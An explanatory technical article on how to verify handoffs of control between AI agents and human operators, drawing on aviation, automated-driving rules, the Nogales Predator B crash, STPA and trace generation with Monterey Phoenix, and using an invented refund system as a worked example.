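# Verifying handoffs of control between AI systems and human operators

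## What a handoff of control is and how it fails

In a handoff of control, one party (the giver) passes authority to act on a task to another (the receiver). Either party can be a human or an AI. For example, a car that steers itself on the motorway returns the wheel to its driver before the exit, a customer-service agent built on a language model passes a large refund to a manager, or a pilot switches on the autopilot. The giver stops acting and the receiver starts. Failures often occur at this point even when both parties do their own jobs well, and verifying a handoff means looking for those failures before anyone depends on the system. Much of the thinking comes from aviation and medicine, where people handed control to one another long before they could hand it to software.

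### The parts of a handoff

Hospitals have had to define handoffs carefully. *Tool*, a handoff guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a handoff as a transfer of information together with authority and responsibility. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, calls it "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility", as quoted in AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*. Acceptance matters because, under the AHRQ guidance, a doctor going off duty remains responsible until the colleague coming on has acknowledged the handoff.

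Writers on AI sometimes use "handoff" more loosely. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) counts as a handoff any point where a model's output passes to a downstream component, whether or not decision authority goes with it. In that sense, a model makes a handoff when it proposes schedules to an optimiser that then picks one, but it does not hand off control. A useful test of whether control has passed is who can still refuse the action after the message is sent.

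A complete handoff has six parts: a trigger, an offer, an acceptance, a transfer of information, a release and a fallback. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that stay in their lane for long stretches without driver input, includes all six.

The trigger is the event that calls for the handoff. It may be a motorway exit known in advance, a stretch of missing lane markings, a system failure, or a driver who has left the seat for more than a second. The offer, which the regulation calls a transition demand, is a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds. The driver can accept by taking hold of the steering wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking where they are looking. The information handed over includes the system's status and any failure that affects it. The car must also close anything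 else the driver was using on its displays.

The system releases control only after the driver has taken over, and must keep driving until then. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may normally begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, but after a severe failure it may begin at once.

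Flight instructors solved the same problem with speech. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends three calls. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", and the student answers "I have the flight controls". The instructor then repeats the first phrase so the student knows the instructor heard the answer.

### Three directions

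Control can pass from one AI to another, from an AI to a human, or from a human to an AI, and these handoffs tend to fail in different places.

When one AI agent hands a task to another, the receiver will usually accept whatever it is sent, so its acceptance is poor evidence that it has understood the task. More therefore depends on what the giver sends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accordingly defines delegation to include clear specifications of roles and boundaries, as well as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

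When control passes from an AI system to a human, that person may be busy, absent or badly informed. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, distinguish two kinds of handoff: a person sees the automation doing something wrong and steps in, or the automation reaches its limits and disconnects. The second kind happened on Air France flight 447, at night in a storm over the ocean, when frozen sensors gave conflicting airspeeds and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not chosen when to take over, and a stream of error messages did little to explain why they had to. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, that escalating to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond.

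When a human hands control to an AI, the main worry is that the system will take over in conditions it cannot handle. The United Nations regulation therefore allows the lane-keeping system to activate only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if the driver is available, the self-check has succeeded and the road is of the right type, among other conditions. If one of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally start handing control back to the driver.

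The rules for passing control from a machine to a person can differ from the rules for passing it back. In the mathematical model of human-robot teams in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control without the robot's agreement, but control returns to the robot only if both agree. Cars mostly follow the same pattern, except that a lane-keeping system may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it has determined that the input would cause an imminent collision. These rules all depend on there being a driver, but in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

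### Six ways to fail

Handoffs fail in six main ways, each shown here with an invented example.

1. Nobody in control: a warehouse robot stops and calls its operator, who assumes that it will restart by itself.
2. Two parties in control: a frightened student keeps pulling on the controls while the instructor tries to recover the aircraft.
3. Disagreement about who is in control: a driver believes that the car is still steering after the system has switched off.
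4. Lost information: an agent discovers that an approval is missing, but its summary for the next agent leaves this out.
5. Late transfer: a car alerts its driver when no amount of braking can prevent the collision.
6. No way back: an operator puts a drone into autonomous flight and then loses the radio link needed to resume control.

Several of these can occur together. When the parties disagree about who has control, either nobody acts because each believes the other has it, or both try to control the task at once. The FAA circular attributes numerous accidents to poor communication or misunderstanding about who was flying. Mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about the state the automation is in, is a closely related problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends explicitly recording, for each transfer, who or what had control,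 when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. The last entry is easy to leave out, but without it someone reading the log can't tell a completed handoff from an offer that nobody accepted.

When control is transferred too late, the receiver cannot make up for it by responding well. Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end crashes in their data on automated vehicles. In three, the operator needed to brake harder. In the other seven, intervention was not possible because avoiding the crash would have required a deceleration of more than 0.7 g (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity).

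### The Predator B at Nogales

At about 03:50 on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to patrol the southern border. The manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, supplied the pilots, who flew it from a ground station at Sierra Vista. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs what happened, in places to the second.

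The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position kept the engine's fuel valve open, the middle position closed it, and the aft position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the iris and normally sat in the middle, which locked the iris setting. If that console took over flying with its lever still in the middle, the fuel valve would close and the engine would stop.

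A checklist addressed this by requiring the pilot to match the levers on the second console to those on the first before moving control. It also required pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. The need for a switch was foreseeable, because a log listed 16 console lockups since December 2005 and trouble with the first console had already delayed this flight's take-off.

The accident pilot took over from a colleague at 03:00, after a briefing he described as normal. Soon afterwards, the first console froze. He told the Border Patrol agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. There was no second pilot, and the avionics technician did not stand in as co-pilot for the checklist, although the agency's procedures required it. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system but did not use the checklist. He told investigators he had been in a hurry.

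Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57. The recorded data show the lever in the stop position one second later, and an engine-out warning appeared on a lower display at 03:33:01. The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, gives some of the reasons. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, which a camera operator does not use. The lower display mixed the engine warning with others in no order of priority, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had been lost.

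By the technician's account, the pilot then said that the second console had locked up too. The NTSB concluded from the telemetry that the console was working and that, with a quick diagnosis, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine. Instead, the two men made another handoff, from human to machine. The technician switched off the ground terminal that carried the radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, an autonomous climb followed by a preset course. Without engine power, the aircraft could not climb, and it sank below the radio's line of sight. The satellite link might have offered another route, but the aircraft had shut it down to save battery power, and the automatic ignition would not work without that link. Shortly after the terminal went off, an instructor came in, looked at the controls and said that they were in the wrong positions. Nobody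 re-established contact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot had been approved to fly only with an instructor present in the station. He had 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of his experience with unmanned aircraft was on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and his training record showed that he had not done the handover exercises on the ground or in the air.

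The NTSB rightly looked beyond the pilot. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard had shut down after a change of operating positions, though the crew restarted it. In its letter, the NTSB treats the lever's double function as a hazard in its own right and mentions a proposed design change that would block the transfer whenever the levers' settings differ. This seems a better remedy than a checklist, which depends on a hurried person to match the settings. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) also recommends having a backup pilot, or someone who provides equivalent safety, readily available during operations.

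The switch between consoles at 03:32:57 had the structure of a handoff, although authority did not strictly change hands because the same man sat at both. It failed because the lever settings were not transferred with control. The later resort to the lost-link procedure was a full handoff, and there was no way to hand control back.

### Why testing each party alone is not enough

The fault at Nogales was in the transfer of control from one console to the other. Each console could have passed a test on its own, because a middle lever position is correct for a camera and a forward position is correct for an engine in flight.

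The same can happen with software agents. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reviewer with the full record identifies an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A second step writes the handoff, and a separate executor chooses an action without access to the full policy record. The reviewer may be right about the obstacle and the executor may respond sensibly to the text it receives, yet the forbidden action goes ahead because the handoff mentioned the requirement without saying it was binding. Testing the reviewer would not reveal this failure, and neither would testing the executor with well-written handoffs.

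To test one party to a handoff alone, a tester needs a stand-in for the other, and the stand-in will behave as the tester expects the real party to behave. For example, it might always answer promptly and never reverse a decision. If the tester's expectation is wrong, the test contains the same mistake as the design. Separate tests are still worth doing, since an agent that misreads amounts on its own will also misread them when working with the other party, but they cannot show that each party's assumptions match how the other behaves.

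Running the whole system is a better test, but *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) warns that success on the overall task is not a reliable sign that tests have exercised the connections between agents. For example, if a system issues a hundred correct refunds and none of them needed approval, the handoff to the human approver hasn't been tested.

### A small refund system

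Consider an online shop's refund system. The system is invented and its numbers are illustrative.

A triage agent receives a customer's request and passes the case to a refund agent. The refund agent asks a human for approval if the amount is above $100, or if the customer is new and the evidence is incomplete. Otherwise, it pays directly. The human can approve the refund, change the amount and approve it, reject it, or not respond. The procedure has no instruction for what to do if the human doesn't respond. The customer can cancel at any time, and the system records the cancellation, but no step reads it.

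The refund agent pays an established customer $60 without asking for approval, even if the receipt is missing. It asks before paying $60 to a new customer whose receipt is missing, and it always asks before paying $250. Amount, customer and evidence each have two relevant values, which makes eight kinds of case, and five of them go to the approver.

The system is small, but it has handoffs in all three directions: from the triage agent to the refund agent, from the refund agent to the approver, and from the approver back to the refund agent when the approver allows a payment. It also has two defects. If the approver doesn't respond, the refund agent keeps waiting with no fallback, and the approver may not have seen the question. If the customer cancels while the approver is deciding, an approval can still lead to a payment the customer no longer wants.

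### Models, states, traces and rules

Both defects are easy to spot in a paragraph of prose, but they would be hard to spot in a procedure with forty steps. A model helps because it is a simplified description of what each party may do and in what order, precise enough for a computer to explore. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe such a model in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* as a set of variables and the transitions between their values.

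A state is the value of every variable at one moment. For the refund system, it would include who holds the case, the amount, the approver's answer, if any, and whether the customer has cancelled. A trace is one complete sequence of events. In one trace, the customer asks for $250, the triage agent passes the case on, the refund agent asks the approver, the customer cancels, the approver approves, and the refund agent pays. A rule is a requirement that every trace must meet. This trace breaks the rule "the refund agent never pays after a cancellation". Some rules are specific to one system, but seven general rules, called the handoff rules, apply to every handoff.

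Exploring a model means having a computer work through the states that the description allows. Because the model permits cancellation at every step, the search will reach the case where a customer cancels at an awkward moment, even if nobody thought of it. Testing a running system means trying chosen cases on the real software, and where possible with the real people, and observing what happens. Each run yields one trace, and an agent built on a language model may produce a different trace when given the same case again.

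The two methods can therefore disagree. Exploration may find no violation in a procedure that the deployed agent does not follow, and testing may miss a failure because the situation that triggers it never arose during the tests. Bolton and colleagues call the first difficulty the problem of model validity. If the model does not match the system, the analysis may report problems the system does not have or miss problems it does have.

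## Listing the handoffs and writing the rules they must satisfy

Verification starts with a list of every handoff path, meaning every route by which control can pass from one party to another. A path missing from the list gets no rule and no test, so most of the effort should go into finding the paths that nobody wrote down.

### Building the list

The easiest handoffs to list are those declared in code. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, developers declare which agents may hand over to which. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives the example of a triage agent that can pass a conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the toolkit presents each handoff to the language model as a tool it can call, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". Searching for these declarations finds the ordinary transfers between agents, and software can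 extract the whole graph automatically.

The toolkit also lets a manager agent call a specialist as a tool while keeping control of the conversation and the reply. Such a call still belongs on the list of handoffs if it gives the specialist authority over an action. For example, if the specialist can issue refunds itself, the money is gone before the manager sees the result and can refuse.

Approvals appear in the code as pauses. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns a saved state. The application then approves or rejects the pending action, and the run resumes from that state. Each pause creates two paths for control, one to the person and one back. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* points out that an approval request may come from an agent reached through an earlier handoff, or from one nested inside a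 tool. Someone who reads only the top-level agent's handoffs will miss those approvals.

An analyst can find undeclared paths by asking, for each declared path, what happens if the answer never comes, if the task is cancelled or changes during the wait, if either party restarts, or if an outsider intervenes. Logs of past trouble, such as the record of console lockups at Nogales, can also reveal undeclared paths.

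People step in more often than a product's description may suggest. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, gives the example of Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to book tables. In 2019, Google said that about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and 15% of the calls that the AI began needed human intervention. A person therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls.

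For the invented refund system, the list has seven paths.

| Path | Trigger | Giver | Receiver | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer requests a refund | Triage agent | Refund agent | Yes |
| 2 | Amount above $100, or new customer with incomplete evidence | Refund agent | Approver | Yes |
| 3 | Approver allows a payment | Approver | Refund agent | Yes |
| 4 | Approver does not respond | Refund agent | None named | No |
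| 5 | Customer cancels | Whoever holds the case | None named | No |
| 6 | Refund agent restarts during a case | Old run | New run | No |
| 7 | A member of staff steps in | Refund agent | That person | No |

A rejection has no row because it ends the case. Path 3 covers approval of either the requested amount or a different one, and a tester should try both. On path 6 the same agent is on both sides of the handoff, much as the same pilot sat at both consoles at Nogales, but the new run may start without a record of what the old one had already done.

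### Failure-mode tables

The list shows where control passes, and a failure-mode table pairs each interaction with the ways it could fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, adapt such tables to teams of people and AI systems.

An analyst models each party as a loop of four stages: observe, orient (make sense of what it has observed), decide and act. The analyst draws the two loops side by side and marks every arrow that crosses between them. Each crossing arrow ends at the receiver's "observe" stage, since the receiver has to notice a message before using it. The analyst then checks each arrow against a set of generic failures, rewrites those that apply to describe the specific system, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

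The analyst identifies the generic failures by working through sets of questions. Those about the AI system's output cover how often it is acceptable, whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the same input gives the same output, and whether a small change in input causes a large change in output. The analyst also asks how the system reports its confidence and how well it copes near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Those about the human cover whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it.

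The worked example is an imaginary airport where an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. An AI system recommends where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence, and the air traffic controller either accepts the recommendation or follows a different plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. After an aircraft declared a fuel emergency, a controller with a high workload missed an opportunity to land it earlier.

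One row of the table covers the controller reading the recommended sequence. The message passes from the machine's "decide" stage to the human's "observe" stage. The generic failure is that the human cannot understand the output quickly enough, and the specific version is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation.

This failure removes the benefit of having the AI, because the controller must still choose a plan and has less time to do it. If it keeps happening, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, or may follow them without understanding them. Two possible causes are data at the edge of the system's design conditions and a recommended sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in input. The controller could be warned when the system is near its limits, though detecting this may be difficult. Training could help people judge when to rely on the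 system, and monitoring could detect unusual patterns in how people accept recommendations.

Control doesn't pass in this example, since the controller can refuse the recommendation. But the same row is useful for path 2 of the refund system. Suppose the approval request shows $250 and an unexplained risk score, but leaves out the fact that the receipt is missing. A busy approver may approve every such request, or leave them all in the queue.

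Larwood and colleagues do not present their method as exhaustive or as a replacement for established safety engineering. Its main weakness for handoffs is that the rows come from arrows in a diagram. The refund procedure has no arrow for an approver who doesn't respond, so the analyst would have to think of that case unprompted.

### Starting from unsafe actions

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an analyst begins with the losses to avoid. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and only then looks for their causes.

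A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The system does not brake during the landing roll.
- It brakes during a normal take-off.
- It brakes too late after touchdown.
- It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration, so it doesn't apply to a refund payment, but the other three do. The refund agent might fail to pay money that the shop owes, pay after the customer has cancelled, or pay before the approver has answered. An analyst who asks why the agent might fail to pay will soon find the case where the approver doesn't answer, whether or not the diagram has an arrow for it.

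STPA considers the worst case, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if the design already has a safeguard against it. The method can also find accidents in which nothing broke, which have no obvious place in a table of component failures. In one of the handbook's examples, a Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as designed, substituted a missile in a better position and fired a live one.

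Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found everything the traditional methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They advocate the method, so their claim deserves some caution, and the missile case is better evidence.

STPA needs one extension for handoffs, because the danger often lies in a combination of actions by different parties. It may be safe for either the refund agent or a member of staff to pay a refund, but not for both to pay it. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends STPA to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

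A related extension has been useful in training. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied it to a Norwegian course for drone operators, who alternated between running the mission and handling the vehicles. Operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a peer's suggestion, particularly while switching roles, and this contributed to delays. The finding comes from one course, but it concerns the period when a handoff is under way.

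Failure-mode tables work better when a design already exists and the concern is the quality of what one party sends another, such as an unstable or hard-to-read recommendation. STPA works better early in a design, when several parties can act on the same task, or when the danger is a missing, duplicated or late action. If there is time for only one method, STPA is usually the better choice for handoffs, because most of the six failures described earlier involve such actions. In the refund system, STPA would expose the ignored cancellation, while a failure-mode table would do more to improve the approver's screen.

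### Seven handoff rules

Either analysis produces a list of dangers specific to one system. The rules below apply to every handoff, and each prevents a general kind of failure.

1. Exactly one party holds control at any time. This prevents two parties from acting at once, and prevents a task from having nobody in charge.
2. The giver keeps control until the receiver accepts it. This prevents a gap in which the giver has stopped and the receiver has not started.
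3. The giver and the receiver agree about who holds control. This prevents mode confusion, such as a driver's belief that the car is still steering.
4. The receiver gets the state and the binding conditions it needs, and nothing it should not see. A binding condition is an unresolved requirement, such as a missing approval, that forbids an action until someone meets it. This rule prevents both lost information and leaks.
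5. Every offer gets an answer in time or goes to a named fallback. This prevents late transfers and endless waiting.
6. An approval covers only the state that the approver saw. This prevents stale approvals, in which the facts change between the approval and the action.
7. An authorised party can take control back. This prevents a handoff with no way to reverse it.

The rules allow a supervisor to have the right to override a machine. The supervisor does not hold control until they use that right, so rules 1 and 7 are compatible. When they do use it, taking control also counts as accepting it, which satisfies rule 2.

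Rule 2 prevents a giver from sending an offer and stopping work, but without rule 5 the giver could wait forever for an acceptance. The UN regulation on lane-keeping cars requires both rules.

Rule 7 needs a stated limit, because taking back control of a task does not undo what has already happened. In the refund system, a staff member can take back a case until the payment goes out, but may not be able to recover the money afterwards.

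Checking the seven refund paths against the rules shows where the procedure is weak. The silent approver on path 4 breaks rule 5. The ignored cancellation on path 5 breaks rule 6 if the refund agent pays on an outdated approval. It also breaks rule 7 because the customer has no effective way to withdraw the request. On path 6, the old run and the new run could both pay, which would break rule 1. Path 7 breaks rule 3 if a staff member takes over and the refund agent doesn't register the change.

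The rules also need specific values before anyone can check them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They use STPA to derive the requirement that the agent promptly notify attendees of any change. Because "promptly" is too vague to verify, they specify instead that one email to every attendee must directly follow each calendar update. For the refund system, with 24 hours as an illustrative limit, rule 5 might become "if the approver has not responded within 24 hours, the case goes to the duty manager, and nobody pays in the meantime". A reviewer can check a procedure against rules in this form, but using a model checker requires translating them into logical formulas.

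### What the receiver should see

Rule 4 sets two limits on the information that passes with control, and a test at Meta in 2026 shows how difficult the upper limit can be. Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can phone US businesses to book haircuts, check stock or collect quotes. In September, Reuters reported that Meta had tried passing some of these calls to human contractors (published in The Business Times as *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*).

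Meta had a practical reason for handing AI calls to people, since one employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. Meta turned on the human callers for half of its employees, who could opt out. A vice-president wrote that some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate above the AI's own, to between 95% and 98%.

Employees objected that users had shared their information with a machine and might not want a stranger to have it. One warned that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) describes a tester who learned only after the call that a human had made it. The tester couldn't see the handoff, so they had no chance to withhold anything.

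Meta told employees that the contractors had received extensive training in keeping data safe. An employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. That objection is right for rule 4, which concerns what information reaches contractors, because training only affects what they do with it afterward. The vice-president acknowledged that starting the test without proper disclosures had been "a miss" and said that Meta had withdrawn the feature for the time being. A spokesperson described employees' response as overwhelmingly positive and said the test was meant to gather feedback on protections before any public release. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reported that by November, paying subscribers could have Muse make calls for them.

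Disclosure would have dealt with the surprise, but not with the amount of information shared. The designer also has to decide what information each kind of call requires. To book a haircut, a contractor needs the salon's number, a name and some acceptable times. Negotiating a cable bill may also require account details. Neither job requires the rest of the user's conversation with Muse. Sending too little is also a failure, because a contractor who doesn't know which times are acceptable can't complete the booking.

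A designer can then enforce the decision in software. OpenAI's toolkit, for instance, offers optional filters on what a receiving agent sees. It also lets the giver attach structured data, such as the reason for an escalation. A short form with fixed fields is easier to check than a free-text summary.

Doshi and colleagues propose going further by labelling data as private or public, so that a separate program can block forbidden transfers. In their example, a user of a calendar agent adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A second language model could screen outgoing emails, but it might not recognise that the appointment's title was sensitive. A block based on labels doesn't depend on that judgement, although somebody still has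 to label the data correctly.

### Specifying the trigger

The rules govern a handoff once it has begun, so the designer must also specify when it should begin. The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, such as the refund system's $100. The designer can also compare the expected losses from switching and not switching. Mirsky and colleagues note that researchers studying transfer of control have long weighed the quality of each party's decisions against delays and the burden of coordination.

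*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, from August 2026, works out such a rule in detail. At each time step, the rule compares the expected future cost with the machine in control and with the human in control. The difference, D, is positive when the human would do better. The other inputs are the human's switching cost (h), the machine's switching cost (a), and the probability (p) that the human overrides the machine when it has not asked for help.

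If the human has control, the two should switch only when the machine's advantage exceeds h + a. If the machine has control, they can switch by an override or an agreed handoff. An override succeeds with probability p, so its average net benefit is pD − h, and it is worth attempting when D is at least h/p. An agreed handoff always succeeds and has a net benefit of D − h − a, so it is the better option when D exceeds a/(1 − p). Overriding can therefore be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a).

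The paper's simulation sets h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, which makes that minimum 0.6. With p at 0.7, the human should override when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handoff when D is higher. With p at 0.3, overriding is never best, and an agreed handoff is best only when D exceeds 0.5. The paper's theorem puts this boundary at a/(1 − p), or about 0.29, which conflicts with the paper's own table of costs. If D were 0.4, following the theorem would mean incurring a cost of 0.5 to avoid a cost of 0.4. An implementation of the rule should therefore compare the costs directly.

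The simulated task was to bring a small drone down to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Over 1,000 runs, the switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human kept control throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. These reductions of 6% and 11% are much smaller than the 35% and 47% in the paper's conclusion. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the tracking error passed a fixed limit, had a cost of 55.3. This was worse than never switching, so a plausible threshold can be harmful if it ignores the cost of the switch.

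These runs used a formula in place of a human operator. The simulated operator shared the machine's objective, controlled the drone in a fixed way and had a known value of p at every step. It always took part in an agreed handoff when the handoff was worthwhile, and control passed within one step. A real operator might be looking elsewhere, which rule 5 is meant to handle. The single number p also represents trust, workload and task importance together. The paper proposes estimating p from how often an operator has intervened before, but leaves calibration against real operators to future work.

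The same reasoning can test the refund system's threshold, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose that 2% of ordinary refund requests are wrong, that a review costs $2 of the approver's time, and that the approver catches every error. A review then pays for itself on refunds above $100, where 2% of the amount exceeds $2. If 10% of requests from new customers with incomplete evidence are wrong, reviewing those pays for itself above $20, so the existing procedure sends the approver some cases too small to be worth reviewing. If the approver catches only half the errors, both thresholds double.

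## Generating every sequence of events a procedure allows

Someone who checks a procedure against the seven rules by reading it has to think of each awkward case on their own. A procedure model reduces this need, because a computer can use it to generate every trace the procedure permits. Mikhail Auguston created Monterey Phoenix, a language and tool for this purpose, at the US Naval Postgraduate School. It can describe people, software, hardware and the environment in the same terms, and its users do not need to be experts in formal methods.

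### Events, parties and interactions

A Monterey Phoenix model consists of events, such as actions, conditions and outcomes, and two relations between them: precedence, where one event must happen before another, and inclusion, where one event contains others. In an example from *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016), the event "send" includes preparing a message and sending it, and the message must be sent before it is received.

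A few patterns cover most procedures:

- `A: B C;` means that A includes B, followed by C.
- `A: (B | C);` means that A includes either B or C.
- `A: [B];` means that B may or may not happen.
- `A: (* B *);` means that B happens any number of times, or never.
- `A: {B, C};` means that B and C both happen, in any order or at once.

The modeller describes each party separately and then adds the interactions as constraints. In one of Revill's examples, two drones fight. Each shoots once, hits or misses, and then either goes down or returns to base. Each drone has four possible behaviours, so the pair has 16 combinations. Many of these are absurd, such as a drone going down when its opponent missed. The constraints pair each hit by one drone with the loss of the other, and require the hit to come first. Four combinations remain: both drones go down, neither does, only the first does, or only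 the second does.

A Monterey Phoenix model starts from every combination of events, and its author has to rule out those that cannot happen, whereas a flowchart contains only the interactions its author thought to draw. In a U.S. Navy article, Kristin Giammarco, a systems engineering professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the process to watching what a child does with a set of instructions.

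### Scope and its limits

A procedure that contains a loop can permit infinitely many traces, so the modeller sets a scope, which is a limit on repetitions. In the air combat model, each drone on a side counts as a repetition, so at scope 2 each side has one or two drones. The tool is guaranteed to generate every trace up to the chosen scope. The number of traces can grow steeply as the scope rises, and users usually choose a scope between 1 and 3.

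Revill justifies stopping so early with the computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most flaws in a model show up in small examples. Many handoff failures fit this description, since two parties and one badly timed message are enough to cause them. Revill also cites a check in Giammarco's 2012 doctoral dissertation, which used a different tool at scopes from 3 to 20 and found no behaviour at scope 20 that was absent at scope 3. That is encouraging, but it is a single check, and because the hypothesis covers most flaws rather than all of them, a serious one could still be missed.

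The hypothesis is least reliable when the design contains a number larger than the scope. Suppose an approver's screen lists only the ten newest cases, so an eleventh request pushes the oldest out of sight. No trace with three cases would reveal this. An analyst can look for such numbers in queue lengths, retry limits and team sizes, and either raise the scope or shrink the number in the model. If the modelled screen lists only two cases, the fault appears at scope 3.

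### The refund system's 14 traces

The invented refund system is small enough to work through by hand. A case settles when the refund agent pays or the approver rejects the request, and it is pending until then. It can go five ways: direct payment, approval, edit (the approver changes the amount and approves it), rejection or silence. The customer can cancel while the case is pending, cancel after it settles, or not cancel. That gives 15 combinations, but one is impossible because a case that meets with silence never settles, so the customer can't cancel it after settlement. The system therefore allows 14 traces.

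| | No cancellation | Cancellation while pending | Cancellation after settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Paid | **Paid after cancellation** | Paid, then cancelled |
| Approval | Paid | **Paid after cancellation** | Paid, then cancelled |
| Edit | New amount paid | **New amount paid after cancellation** | New amount paid, then cancelled |
| Rejection | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, then cancelled |
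| Silence | **Unsettled, no owner** | **Unsettled, no owner** | Impossible |

In three traces, payment follows a cancellation, and in two, the case ends unsettled with no owner. In the first of the three, the customer cancels in the short interval before the refund agent pays directly, with no approver involved. This trace is easy to miss because a designer who worries about cancellations will probably picture a customer changing their mind during the approver's long deliberation.

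The 14 traces are not equally likely, since most customers never cancel, so five bad traces do not mean that the procedure fails 36% of the time. The traces show which failures the procedure permits, but estimating how often those failures happen requires other evidence.

The set of 14 traces is complete only for the events in the model. The model leaves out the amount, the customer's history and the receipt, since these only determine whether the refund agent asks for approval, so the traces cannot show an agent paying $250 without asking. It also leaves out restarts and staff interventions (paths 6 and 7 on the list of handoffs), so no trace shows an old run and a new run both paying. Slips such as approving the wrong case are also missing, although a modeller can add human errors systematically.

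The repair needs three changes. First, the refund agent reads the cancellation record at the moment of payment and at every deadline, and closes the case unpaid if the customer has cancelled. Second, the duty manager takes over after 24 hours of silence, as in the example for rule 5, and can approve, edit or reject the request. Third, if the duty manager does not answer within another 24 hours, the refund agent closes the case unpaid and invites the customer to apply again.

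The repaired procedure has 25 traces. The first four rows of the table still give 12, though three of those traces now end with the case closed unpaid. If the approver is silent and the customer cancels before the first deadline, the case closes, which adds one trace. Otherwise the duty manager approves, edits, rejects or stays silent, and each of these four outcomes has the same three possibilities for cancellation, which adds 12. No trace contains a payment after a cancellation, and every trace ends with the case settled or closed.

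Without the third change there would be 24 traces, and two would again leave a case unsettled, this time because the duty manager was silent. This mistake is easy to make when adding a fallback, because the fallback is itself a handoff and needs its own fallback. The first change doesn't prevent the original failure if reading the record and paying are separate steps, because a cancellation can come between them.

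### The drone at its fuel limit

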